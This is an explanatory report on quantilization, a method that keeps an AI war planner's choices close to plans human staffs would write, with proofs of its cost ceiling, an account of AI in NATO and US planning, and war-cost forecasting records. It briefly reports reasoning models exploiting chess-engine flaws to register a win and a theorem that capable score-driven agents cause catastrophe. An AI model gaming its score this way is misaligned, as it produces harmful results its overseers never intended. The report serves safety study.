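# Holding an AI War Planner Close to Human Plans: Quantilization and the Unforeseen Costs of War

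## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Quantilization is a method for limiting how hard an AI system optimizes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper as an alternative to the maximizer, a system that always takes the option with the highest score. MIRI's post announcing the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. War planning raises the same worry with more at stake. An AI strategist, a system that proposes or chooses plans for a campaign or a whole war, needs an explicit measure of success to rank those plans, and no such measure can cover everything that a war might damage.

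### A plan with the harm left out

In an invented example, an army has to drive an enemy force out of a border province. Its AI strategist gives every plan 100 points, then subtracts one for each day of fighting and one for every hundred of the army's own casualties. The best plan from the army's officers is a river crossing followed by an encirclement. They expect 40 days of fighting and 1,500 casualties, so it scores 45. The AI strategist finds a plan that scores 66. It opens by destroying power stations and rail junctions deep inside the enemy's country. The force in the province then runs out of fuel and gives up on day 25, by which time the army has suffered 900 casualties.

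The score is calculated correctly, but the same power stations ran the water pumps and hospitals of several cities, and people there keep dying through the winter after the fighting stops. The enemy government, with little information because its networks are down, may mistake the strikes for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Whoever governs the country after the war inherits it without electricity. These are the plan's hidden costs, meaning harms that it causes but the score leaves out. They are also part of the reason it scores so well, since the plan is fast and spares the army's own soldiers by shifting the damage to where the score doesn't count it.

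Adding the missing item to the score may not solve the problem. Suppose the army now subtracts points for every civilian its weapons kill. The winter deaths come from dirty water, so they still don't lower the power-station plan's score, and that plan may well rank first again. Someone can add a term for water too, but then any other harm the score omits can cause the same problem.

American commanders made this kind of mistake without AI in the Vietnam War, when they measured progress under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara by counting enemy dead. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, lists this "body count" among the historical failures of measurement in war and describes a similar danger in AI planning tools that exclude moral, human and contextual factors.

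### Why more search makes it worse

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. With an AI strategist, this can happen simply because the program searches more plans, even if the scoring and the pool of plans stay the same. Suppose that one plan in a thousand resembles the power-station plan, and that plans of this kind outscore all the others. Officers with time to work up ten plans have about a 1 percent chance of including one. A program that draws a thousand plans from the same pool has a 63 percent chance, and one that draws ten thousand is almost certain to find one. A maximizer that finds such a plan will choose it, because it always takes the plan with the highest score.

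That calculation assumes that the ruinous plans rank at the very top. There is some reason to expect this, because a plan that need not avoid some harm has more freedom to do well on everything else. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further, arguing that when a score omits something that matters, optimization will trade away any amount of it for an arbitrarily small gain in the score. In the paper's example, reasoning models instructed to beat a chess engine often exploited flaws in the software to register a win, once they had inferred that they would lose by legal play.

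Checking the score beforehand may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a toy system with three possible outputs, two that each occur 49 percent of the time and a third that occurs 2 percent of the time. The reward is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature. On the system's ordinary outputs, the reward rises and falls with quality, so a designer who tested it would have reason to be satisfied. Yet the rare third output earns the highest reward, mainly because of the irrelevant feature, and the harder the system optimizes, the more often it produces that output. A review, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports more generally that strong optimization pushes a system towards outputs that were scarce in the data behind the score, where the score becomes unreliable. By the same reasoning,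 a war score that fits fifty past campaigns well is good evidence about similar plans but weak evidence about a plan that no staff has tried.

Most cases of reward hacking so far, meaning cases where a system exploits a flaw in its score, have been harmless. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based score brings about a catastrophe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it could do little harm because it would struggle to get a single change accepted, but a skilled agent could be dangerous. They argue that specifying a safe score would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want, which is the problem with adding terms to the army's formula one at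 a time. The theorem does not show that any planning system of 2026 is capable enough to meet its conditions. The paper also shows that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still yields something valuable. Quantilization is an attempt at a limit of that general sort, although it restricts the choice of plan rather than the system's abilities.

### How a headquarters arrives at a plan

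Any such limit has to fit into the way armed forces already plan. Doctrine is the published principles and procedures by which a force plans and fights. It carries real authority. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026), for example, describes itself as a primer and defers to joint and service doctrine. Staff officers apply doctrine when they do a commander's analysis and paperwork. Much of their work is clerical. They collect bridge load limits, transport timetables, and stocks of ammunition and spare parts, often from computer systems that do not share data. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) puts this effort at hundreds of hours before the analysis begins.

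This report mostly concerns the operational level of war. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) places this level between strategy, which sets the aims of a war, and tactics, which deals with single tasks and fights. Operational planning turns the aims into a sequence of actions that many units can carry out together.

The U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)* sets out the American version in seven steps. After initiation comes mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the higher command wants done, with which forces and under what restrictions. The staff then develops several courses of action, each a candidate plan for reaching the objective, and wargames them by playing each one out against the enemy's likely responses. Comparison and approval follow, and the staff then writes up the chosen course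 as a full plan or order. Other countries do much the same. In a Sri Lanka Navy text, the staff compares the remaining courses with fixed criteria and with each other, and the commander decides.

Those criteria are already a rough score. A human staff avoids maximizing it blindly partly because a course of action must pass a second set of tests to be considered at all. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires it to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable from the others, and complete. It explains "acceptable" as "Worth the cost", without listing which costs count. That vagueness is useful because an officer can reject the power-station plan as unacceptable even if nobody thought of water pumps when they wrote the criteria. An officer can also miss the problem, or see it and let the plan through, but the process allows an unlisted harm to count,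 which a numerical score does not.

### AI in planning headquarters by late 2026

The headquarters that do this work now use AI, though more to assist staff than to devise strategy. NATO's operational command committed to the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, in April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Maven connects the alliance's command systems and lets staff run AI models, such as Mistral's and Meta's, on the combined data. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared for NATO's classified network, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* reports that about 550 people used it at that centre during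 exercises. Users built more than 50 applications in it over 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

The figures measure access and activity, and are weaker evidence of how much Maven is used for planning. The Joint Warfare Centre's commander cited writing the exercise script and generating the opposing side's responses as examples of what Maven did in the 2026 exercise Steadfast Deterrence. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a NATO headquarters about to receive the system, told Janes that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

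The American project Thunderforge deals more directly with plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to the technology industry, chose Scale AI to build it for the US commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reported that the military wanted a tool that could draft operation plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages and risks. By June 2025 the Pacific command was preparing to try it in a headquarters exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). By October 2026 both commands were using it. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that planning teams with such tools finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good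 as that of control groups.

That number deserves some suspicion because it appears in promotion for a Scale AI eBook, and the "leading defense research organization" behind the test is unnamed. The advertisement, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, also broadens the result by applying the saving to "strategic and operational planning time", although mission analysis is only one of seven steps. In any case, comparing speed and output quality with a control group's reveals little about hidden costs.

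The best-documented use of AI in combat is targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Maven with Anthropic's Claude model to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets during the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Picking targets is a narrower job than designing a campaign, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project to use AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", as Defense One (2026) reported.

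### Drafting options and choosing between them

Officials say that AI will offer options and humans will make the decisions. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises commanders options within seconds and says they remain in charge of every decision. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a similar view from US Air Force planning experiments, in which AI produced more plans and worked faster, but people still had to check the plans and choose among them. No public account describes an AI system choosing a campaign plan on its own authority.

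The line is less firm than it looks, because whoever draws up a shortlist has done most of the choosing. Scale AI describes Thunderforge's goal as agents that run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. Another of the company's papers, on "agentic warfare", describes a maximizer: such systems would run millions of simulations and refine courses of action "to maximize the probability of victory". If a program searches ten thousand plans and shows the commander the three with the highest scores, all three may be variants of the power-station plan, and the commander can choose only among plans that the search has already selected for their hidden costs.

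A commander could still send all three back. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that this will happen reliably, because people tend to defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. An essay in War on the Rocks makes a related argument against using AI as a "planning optimizer", because algorithms cannot settle what deserves priority and their speed can leave too little time for judgement. So the problem of hidden costs arises once a score and a large search determine which plans a human sees, even if a human still makes the decision.

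### The proposal

Quantilization is a form of mild optimization, a family of methods that look for good plans but deliberately stop short of the highest-scoring one. In war planning, a quantilizer would start with the plans that human staffs would plausibly write for the situation, weighted by how likely a staff is to write each one. These weights are called the base distribution. It would then rank the plans by the score, keep the best fraction q, and pick one of those at random according to the weights. With q at one tenth, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times what it would be if the army took a plan from the staff. The power-station plan may well be among the best tenth, but if staffs write such a plan one time in a thousand, the quantilizer picks it at most one time in a hundred, while a maximizer with enough search picks it every time.

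Someone has to choose which human plans the method imitates. It has no independent test for harm and avoids it only to the extent that those plans do, so if they routinely wreck power grids, its plans will too. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that the method is no "magic bullet" and depends strongly on this choice.

Someone also has to decide how small to make q. A smaller fraction gives higher-scoring plans but a weaker limit on expected hidden cost, which could rise a hundredfold if q is one hundredth. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes q as a knob that will seemingly improve performance while raising the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". A headquarters that lowered q a little after each successful exercise would see better scores every time and might get no warning before a bad plan came up.

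All of this comes from AI theory. Taylor wrote about software agents in general, and no armed force appears to have published a trial of quantilization in planning. The nearest evidence comes from strategy games, military experiments with AI planning aids and the record of past wars, most of it gathered for other purposes.

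## How does a quantilizer choose a plan, and what does it guarantee?

MIRI summarizes Taylor's definition of quantilization as "selecting a random action in the top n% of actions" from a base distribution, with the actions sorted by expected utility. Utility is a score, and expected utility is that score averaged over the ways things might turn out. A plan's score is always a forecast, because nobody knows beforehand how many days a campaign will last. Taylor wrote about the idea shortly before the workshop paper, in a September 2015 post that is the earliest listed on the *Quantilization* topic page of the forum LessWrong.

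### From the staff's plans to a single pick

The "top fraction" is a fraction of probability, so a plan that staffs write often takes up more of it than a plan they rarely write. Suppose that, for the border province in the earlier example, staffs would only ever write five courses of action. With q at 0.2, the choice works out like this:

| Course of action | Score | Chance that a staff writes it | Chance that the quantilizer picks it |
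|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing and encirclement | 45 | 5% | 25% |
| Night attack along the railway | 41 | 10% | 50% |
| Siege of the provincial capital | 36 | 15% | 25% |
| Advance on a broad front | 30 | 30% | 0% |
| Slow artillery campaign | 22 | 40% | 0% |

The last column comes from adding up the staff's chances, starting with the highest-scoring plan, until they reach 20 percent. The river crossing contributes 5 percentage points, the night attack 10, and the siege only 5 of its 15, which leaves nothing for the two plans below it. Dividing by 0.2 gives these three plans probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. The average score rises from about 30 for the staff to about 41, while a maximizer would get 45 by choosing the river crossing every time. The night attack is twice as likely as the river crossing despite its lower score, because staffs write it twice as often and a higher score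 doesn't make a plan more likely once it is entirely inside the top fraction.

Nobody can list every campaign plan a staff might write, so a working quantilizer would have to draw samples. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests drawing them from a generative model, a program that produces new examples resembling the ones it was trained on. For war planning, this would be a model trained to imitate the choices of human staffs. The AI strategist might draw 1,000 plans from it, score them all, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random. It doesn't need a separate table weighting plans by how common they are, because common plans appear more often among the draws.

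Batch size affects the average score. If the scores of staff plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an exact quantilizer with q at 0.1 averages 95. Drawing 1,000 plans and keeping the best 100 comes within 0.05 points of that average. Drawing ten and taking the best averages about 91.

The batch must also contain at least 1/q plans, so moving from the best tenth to the best hundredth means drawing at least a hundred plans instead of ten. Jermyn doubts that this is worth the computing, since a larger model trained for longer would probably gain more ability for the same money. A commenter on the post replies that quantilizers were never meant to make imitation safer, and that they should be compared with systems that don't imitate at all. For an AI strategist, the comparison would be with a planner that searches freely for the highest score.

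### The ceiling on hidden cost

The guarantee follows from a fact about the table's last column: no plan's chance is more than five times the staff's chance of writing it, and 5 is 1/q. Let B(x) be the chance that a staff writes plan x, and Q(x) the chance that the quantilizer picks it. A plan wholly inside the top fraction gets exactly B(x)/q. A plan that straddles the cut, like the siege, gets that much or less, and a plan below the cut gets zero. So for every plan,

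Q(x) ≤ B(x) / q.

Now let C(x) be the hidden cost of plan x. Multiply both sides by C(x) and add up over all the plans:

Σ Q(x) C(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(x) C(x).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the staff's. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the staff's, which is why 1/q is its cost multiplier. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves a slightly more general version in full.

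The argument makes only one assumption about C, that it is never negative. This may not always be true in war, and the argument needs it because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Nobody needs to know which plans are harmful, or even what kind of harm to look for. The same ceiling applies to each kind of harm separately. With q at 0.1, expected deaths from dirty water and the chance of a nuclear exchange are each at most ten times what they would be under the staff's plans, and nobody has to decide how many deaths equal what risk of escalation.

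The sampled version keeps the same ceiling of B(x)/q on the probability of choosing plan x, even with a small batch, provided the draws come from the staff's distribution. Suppose the AI strategist draws N plans and keeps qN of them. Each draw has a probability B(x) of being plan x and, whatever plan it is, at most a 1/(qN) chance of becoming the final pick. Adding this up over N draws gives a ceiling of N × B(x) × 1/(qN), which equals B(x)/q. Using a small batch does lower the chosen plan's score somewhat.

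A plan that no staff would write has a B(x) of zero, so the quantilizer never picks it. This restriction rules out brilliant inventions as well as terrible ones. But Carey proves that a planner loses the ceiling if it gives any chance to a plan outside the base distribution. The staff's record puts no limit on what such a plan could cost.

### One ruinous plan in a thousand

Suppose staffs are equally likely to write any of 1,000 plans. The plan with the highest score has a hidden cost of 5,000, and the other 999 have a hidden cost of 1 each. The results below are rounded to whole numbers.

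| Planner | Plans it can pick | Chance of the ruinous plan | Expected hidden cost | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (q = 1) | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 51 | 60 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 501 | 600 |
| Maximizer | 1 | Certain | 5,000 | 6,000 |

For q at 0.1, the calculation is 5,000 plus 99, divided by 100. The result is below the ceiling because the ceiling also includes the small hidden costs of the 900 plans below the cut, which the quantilizer never chooses. The maximizer in the last row has a ceiling only because it has to choose from the same 1,000 plans, which makes it a quantilizer with q at 0.001.

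The example is deliberately unfavorable to the quantilizer, since the ruinous plan has the top score. If that plan ranked in the bottom 900 instead, the quantilizer with q at 0.1 would never choose it, and its hidden cost would be 1, below the staff's average. In general, a quantilizer's expected hidden cost can't exceed the average hidden cost of the costliest fraction q of the staff's plans. Here that average is 51, so the table already shows the highest expected hidden cost possible at q = 0.1 with these costs. Using this tighter limit requires knowing how the staff's hidden costs are distributed. Someone who knew only their average would have to use 60.

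*Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The apple is very likely to be sound, even though nobody has inspected any of them. Keeping only the top-scoring apples makes the heap smaller, and in this example the rotten apple always stays in.

The guarantee limits the average hidden cost, but an army that fights one war draws only one plan. With q at 0.1, 99 draws out of 100 have a hidden cost of 1 and the remaining draw has a hidden cost of 5,000. The average is about 51, but no single draw has that cost. The staff would draw a plan with a hidden cost of 5,000 in only one case in 1,000. The guarantee therefore allows the AI to be up to ten times as dangerous as the staff.

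The average does limit the chance of a very large hidden cost. The chance of a hidden cost of 5,000 or more can't be higher than 60 divided by 5,000, or 1.2 percent, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 60. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on what the 5,000 stands for. A commander might accept it for the loss of a bridge the army will need later, but not for a nuclear war.

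### The best score under a given ceiling

If an army accepts a tenfold ceiling, no other rule will find better plans under it than quantilization does. MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way, and the proof is short.

First, a rule can guarantee at most ten times the staff's expected hidden cost, whatever the costs turn out to be, only if it makes no plan more than ten times likelier than the staff does. Suppose a rule makes one plan twelve times likelier. If all the hidden cost lies in that plan, the rule's expected hidden cost is twelve times the staff's, which is above the ceiling.

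Each plan thus has a maximum probability, B(x)/q, and the probabilities must add up to 1. A quantilizer gets the highest possible average score by giving the best plan its full allowance, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. In the five-plan table, another rule could give the siege its full allowance of 75 percent and the river crossing its 25 percent. That rule would stay within the same ceiling of five, but its average score would be about 38 instead of 41.

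To prove this for every case, let S(x) be the score of plan x, M the score at the cut, and R(x) the chances under any other rule that respects the allowances. Then

Σ [Q(x) − R(x)] × [S(x) − M] ≥ 0,

because no term in the sum is negative. Above the cut, the quantilizer gives each plan its full allowance, so R(x) can't be larger than Q(x), and both brackets are positive or zero. Below the cut Q(x) is zero, so neither bracket is positive and their product can't be negative. At the cut itself the second bracket is zero. Since the chances under both rules add up to 1, the terms with M cancel, and what remains is the quantilizer's average score minus the other rule's. The difference is never negative.

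The proof compares rules that must handle any pattern of hidden costs. Someone who knows something about the pattern may do better. In a 2023 post listed on LessWrong, Alex Altair asks why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. In the thousand-plan example, skipping the top ten plans and picking from the next hundred reduces the expected hidden cost from 51 to 1. If scores run evenly from 0 to 100, the average score drops only from 95 to 94.

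But if the ruinous plan ranked 50th, the trimmed rule would still pick it one time in 100, and would have given up a point of score without reducing that risk. It guarantees the same tenfold ceiling. Trimming is sensible if ruinous plans tend to rank at the very top, as the power-station plan did. But it depends on a belief about where harmful plans rank, and quantilization was designed to work without one.

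### Why the pick has to be random

In the thousand-plan example, any rule that always picks the same plan has a cost multiplier of 1,000, wherever that plan ranks, because the rule picks it with certainty while the staff had a one in 1,000 chance of picking it. An officer might still prefer a fixed rule, such as always taking the 50th-best plan, because it sounds less reckless than drawing lots. The 50th plan's hidden cost is only 1 in the example, but if it had been 5,000, the army would have been certain to suffer it.

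The problem is worse for real campaign plans, which fix so many routes, dates and units that the chance of a staff writing any exact plan is far below one in 1,000. The multiplier for choosing such a plan outright is therefore far above 1,000. Carey shows that as the options approach a continuum, any rule that picks a single option can lose without limit. This includes rules that add a plan's score to a measure of its resemblance to human choices and pick the plan with the highest total. In the example, a staff is equally likely to write any of the 1,000 plans, so they would all get the same bonus for resemblance and the rule would pick the ruinous one.

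*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) gives a smaller example. An agent sees equally high rewards in two places, but one of the readings is false. If the agent always goes to the same place, it may miss nearly all the reward a fully informed agent would have gained. Splitting its visits evenly between the two places cuts this worst-case loss in half.

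Quantilization also differs from the older idea of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough, because a quantilizer chooses at random. A satisficer told to find a plan scoring at least 60 may take the power-station plan, which scores 66, because its instructions don't specify which acceptable plan to choose. It might even hand the job to a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to find something good enough. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing over to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. That protection would weaken if staffs routinely handed their planning to such software. *Embedded Agency* is less hopeful, because a quantilizing agent that builds or improves other agents has no special reason to make them quantilizers too.

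A headquarters would be unlikely to accept a single plan drawn at random, since its commander expects several to choose from. A quantilizer can offer several, but this raises the maximum cost multiplier. Suppose it makes three separate draws with q at 0.1 and the commander picks one of the three plans. In the worst case, the commander takes the costly plan whenever it appears, so the multiplier can rise from 10 to 30. If software makes ten draws and passes on only the highest-scoring plan, the multiplier can reach 100, the same as for a single draw with q at 0.01. The maximum can't be calculated from q alone, so an army that reports q would also need to report the number of draws.

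A veto raises the ceiling less. If the commander rejects half of the draws and asks for replacements, any surviving plan becomes at most twice as likely as before, so the multiplier rises from 10 to 20 at worst. If the commander rejects plans because of harms that the score missed, the expected hidden cost may fall sharply. In the thousand-plan example, a commander who always recognized and rejected the ruinous plan would lower the average hidden cost from 51 to 1. A commander who rejected plans for looking too cautious would not get this benefit and might make the ruinous plan more likely.

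### Planning against the worst hidden cost

The ceiling limits only cost, but Taylor also interpreted quantilization as a way to get the best guaranteed result when a plan's true worth is its score minus its hidden cost. The army doesn't know the hidden costs, but it knows that they average no more than some number k across the staff's plans.

Imagine an opponent who assigns the hidden costs as harmfully as that average permits. The opponent knows the army's rule for choosing plans but not how the random draw will fall. The most damaging move is to load all the cost onto the plan whose chance the rule has raised the most. If the rule makes that plan t times likelier than the staff would, the expected hidden cost is t times k. The army can therefore count on its average score minus t × k. For any given t, the quantilizer with q at 1/t has the highest average score, as the optimality proof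 showed. The best rule must then be a quantilizer, and the only decision left is the value of q:

guaranteed worth = average score of the top fraction q − k/q.

*Embedded Agency* states the same result in terms of error. If the score overestimates the worth of the staff's plans by c on average, it overestimates the worth of the quantilizer's choice by at most c/q in expectation. The worst case is when all the overestimation falls on the best-scoring plans. In this form, the limit covers overly optimistic forecasts as well as harms that nobody wrote down. An army can also use the limit to choose q. If the average overestimate for the staff's plans is 6 and the army will tolerate an expected overestimate of 30 for the quantilizer's choice, it should set q at 0.2.

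The formula can also show when q is too small. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, hidden costs are measured in the same points, and k is 6, as in the thousand-plan example.

| q | Average score | Worst expected hidden cost | Guaranteed worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the staff) | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| 0.35 | 82.5 | 17 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 600 | −500 |

Keeping roughly the top third of the staff's plans is best. Keeping only the top tenth gives a lower guarantee than copying the staff, because narrowing from the top third to the top tenth adds 12.5 points of score but up to 43 points of hidden harm. If k is 0.5, however, keeping the top tenth is best and guarantees 90. If k is above 50, no value of q guarantees more than zero. Taylor's version lets the planner decline to act in that case, which for an army would mean not starting the campaign, if a score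 of zero stands for staying at home.

In *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor derives quantilization in another way. An agent tries to raise its average score, but is penalized according to the largest ratio between the probability it gives a plan and the probability the base distribution gives that plan. A quantilizer does best under this penalty. Other penalties, such as one on KL divergence, measure the average difference between the two distributions, so they may let a few plans become far more likely than they were under the base distribution.

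The second reading requires more information than the first. The tenfold ceiling holds whatever the units of harm, and the army doesn't have to estimate anything. To calculate the guaranteed worth, the army must put hidden harm on the same scale as the score and estimate k, the average of something it by definition did not measure. *Embedded Agency* objects that it is unclear how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide what risk is acceptable. An army that believes k is 0.5 will set q at 0.1 and count on a worth of at least 90. If k is really 6, the same setting guarantees only 35, and the army would have had a better guarantee by picking one of its staff's plans at random.

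## Do the hidden costs of war meet the guarantee's conditions?

The ceiling on hidden cost is a multiple of the staff's own average, so it protects an army only if that average is small. Ten times the harm of a typical war may be intolerable. The ceiling also treats everything outside the score as harm, so it doesn't stop an AI strategist that selects on the score from losing any large benefits that the score omits.

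### When the score leaves out benefits too

Suppose the siege in the border-province example takes longer than the river crossing but gives diplomats time to reach a settlement that lasts forty years. The score subtracts a point for every day of the siege and adds nothing for the settlement.

Carey worked out which planner has the best guarantee when unscored effects can be good as well as bad. The proofs assume only that these effects average no worse than −k across the human examples, here the staff's plans. The reasoning is that a teacher who forgets to mention something should still demonstrate it properly. Officers who never wrote "leave the water supply alone" satisfy the assumption if nearly all their plans leave it alone.

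Quantilization has the best guarantee when unscored benefits have an upper limit, c. The basic theory sets c at zero. For a larger c,

guaranteed worth = average score of the top fraction q − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term allows for unscored benefits that offset harms in the staff's average. In the worst case, every plan below the cut has the full unscored benefit c, and the plans above it do enough harm to bring the overall average down to −k. The quantilizer picks only from the plans above the cut, so it gets all of the harm and none of the benefit. The table shows the effect when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 6, as in the earlier example.

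| Largest unscored benefit (c) | Best q | Guaranteed worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 65 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 53 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 46 |
| 44 or more | 1 (copy the staff) | 44 |

Once a plan can have 44 points of unscored benefit, any narrowing of the staff's plans lowers the guarantee. Since 44 points is less than half the range of the scores, the peace settlement would not have to be extraordinarily valuable to provide that much.

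If losses have a limit but benefits have none, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or copying the staff. In the worst case, all the unscored benefits lie in plans below a quantilizer's cut and every plan it picks carries the largest possible loss, so it would do at least as well by picking the top-scoring plan. Copying the staff can be better because it keeps the staff's share of every benefit. With the same numbers, maximizing guarantees 100 minus the largest loss and copying guarantees 44, so maximizing is better only if no plan can lose more than 56 points. That limit would be hard to defend for a war that might turn nuclear.

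When neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only exact copying has any guarantee. Any other rule makes some plan likelier than the staff does, and so makes another less likely. Suppose the likelier plan carries an enormous harm and the other an enormous benefit, sized to cancel in the staff's average. They don't cancel under the new rule, and its expected result gets worse without limit as both grow. A quantilizer that discards only the worst 1 percent of plans is as exposed to this as one that keeps only the best 1 percent.

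War's effects have limits, since only so many people are alive. But if c is as large as the benefit of preventing a world war, the formula leads to much the same choice as having no limit, which is to copy the staff. Quantilizing has the better guarantee only for tasks where the army can argue that unscored benefits are small. That is easier to argue for a plan to move supplies than for a plan to end a war.

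### Harms and benefits that cancel

Taylor raised a related worry early on. Ordinary actions may have very large effects, some good and some bad, through long chains of consequences. If these effects cancel on average, the actions look harmless, but a quantilizer might keep most of the expected harm without keeping the expected benefit.

One way to handle benefits is to define cost as how much worse an action is than doing nothing, or zero if the action is better. Cost is then never negative, so the ceiling holds regardless of any benefits. But the ceiling is now a multiple of the staff's gross harm, which may be large even when their net harm is zero.

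Suppose half of a staff's plans for a border war prevent a later war that would kill 100,000 people, and the other half cause one. On average, the plans cause no net deaths, but their gross harm, which leaves out the deaths prevented, is 50,000 deaths. A quantilizer that happened to keep only the plans that cause the later war would cause 100,000 deaths on average, which is twice the staff's gross harm and well below a tenfold ceiling.

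This can happen only if the score favors the harmful plans. If the score is unrelated to later wars, the top tenth will contain both kinds in equal numbers and their effects will still cancel. There is some reason to expect a connection, because heavy bombing at the start may shorten a campaign and also leave the other side wanting revenge, while a pause for talks adds days. But this is a guess, and measuring the connection would mean following many campaigns for decades.

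Taylor also noted that a superintelligent planner might be able to predict which actions turn out well. A human staff mostly can't predict distant effects, so its choices are close to random with respect to them. A planner that could predict them might rank plans partly by how much those effects added to the score, and the effects would then no longer cancel out.

### What governments expected Iraq and Iran to cost

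To know whether its staff's plans do little hidden harm on average, an army would need a record of the harm its past plans did beyond what the planners counted. The closest substitute is the record of what governments expected wars to cost their own treasuries. Spending is among the easiest effects of war to count, so large errors in forecasting it suggest that estimates of harder-to-count effects are also unreliable.

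In September 2002, six months before the invasion of Iraq, the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Costs of a Potential Conflict with Iraq* (2002) described the total cost as "highly uncertain". According to Government Executive's *Iraq war cost estimated at billions per month* (2002), the office instead estimated $9 billion to $13 billion to deploy the force, $6 billion to $9 billion for each month of combat, $5 billion to $7 billion to bring the troops home, and $1 billion to $4 billion for each month of occupation. It could not estimate how long the combat or occupation would last. The figures also excluded humanitarian aid and rebuilding, according to Dawn's *War with Baghdad to cost $200bn*.

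President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, Lawrence Lindsey, did give a total of $100 billion to $200 billion. *Lindsey is in the Ball Park* (2002), by the House Budget Committee Democratic Staff, defended his figure and reported that the White House budget director, Mitchell Daniels, thought it "very, very, high".

At the top of the Congressional Budget Office's range, a year of occupation would have cost $48 billion. The Iraq war cost $144 billion in 2008, its most expensive year, according to *Iran War Costs* (Kosiak, 2026), a note for the Quincy Institute, which favors military restraint. Inflation explains only a little of the difference. The United States had about 160,000 troops in Iraq that year, more than five years after the invasion.

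According to Fortune (2026), the Congressional Budget Office later put the war's direct costs at $500 billion. In 2006, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes counted more kinds of cost and estimated the total at over $2 trillion. Lindsey's upper figure, which his colleague had thought too high, was therefore too low by a factor of 2.5 on the narrower count and at least 10 on the broader one.

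In *The Economic Consequences of a War with Iraq*, Nordhaus (2002) reviewed several earlier wars and found that nations had consistently underestimated their cost, which suggests that Iraq was not unusual in this respect. CNN/Money (2003) repeated two of the examples: the American Civil War cost the North about 13 times what Lincoln's Treasury secretary had estimated, and in 1967 the Pentagon underestimated the cost of the Vietnam War by 90 percent, a tenfold error. The sample is small, though, and it may be biased because people tend to remember wars that went badly.

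The evidence from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is more mixed. The table shows what American officials said the war had cost the Pentagon by the time they spoke.

| Date in 2026 | Official cost so far |
|---|---|
| First six days of the war | over $11 billion |
| Late April | $25 billion |
| 12 May | $29 billion |
| July | $37.5 billion |
| Mid-September | $43.6 billion |
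| Late October | $47.1 billion |

The first figure comes from *Price tag for Epic Fury tops $11 billion in first six days* (Noury, 2026), and the two spring figures come from *Pentagon Estimate for Iran War Cost Rises to $29 Billion* (Rosenberg, 2026). The July figure comes from *US war in Iran has cost US$37.5 billion so far* (Reuters, 2026), and the last two come from *Iran war has cost Pentagon more than $47B* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

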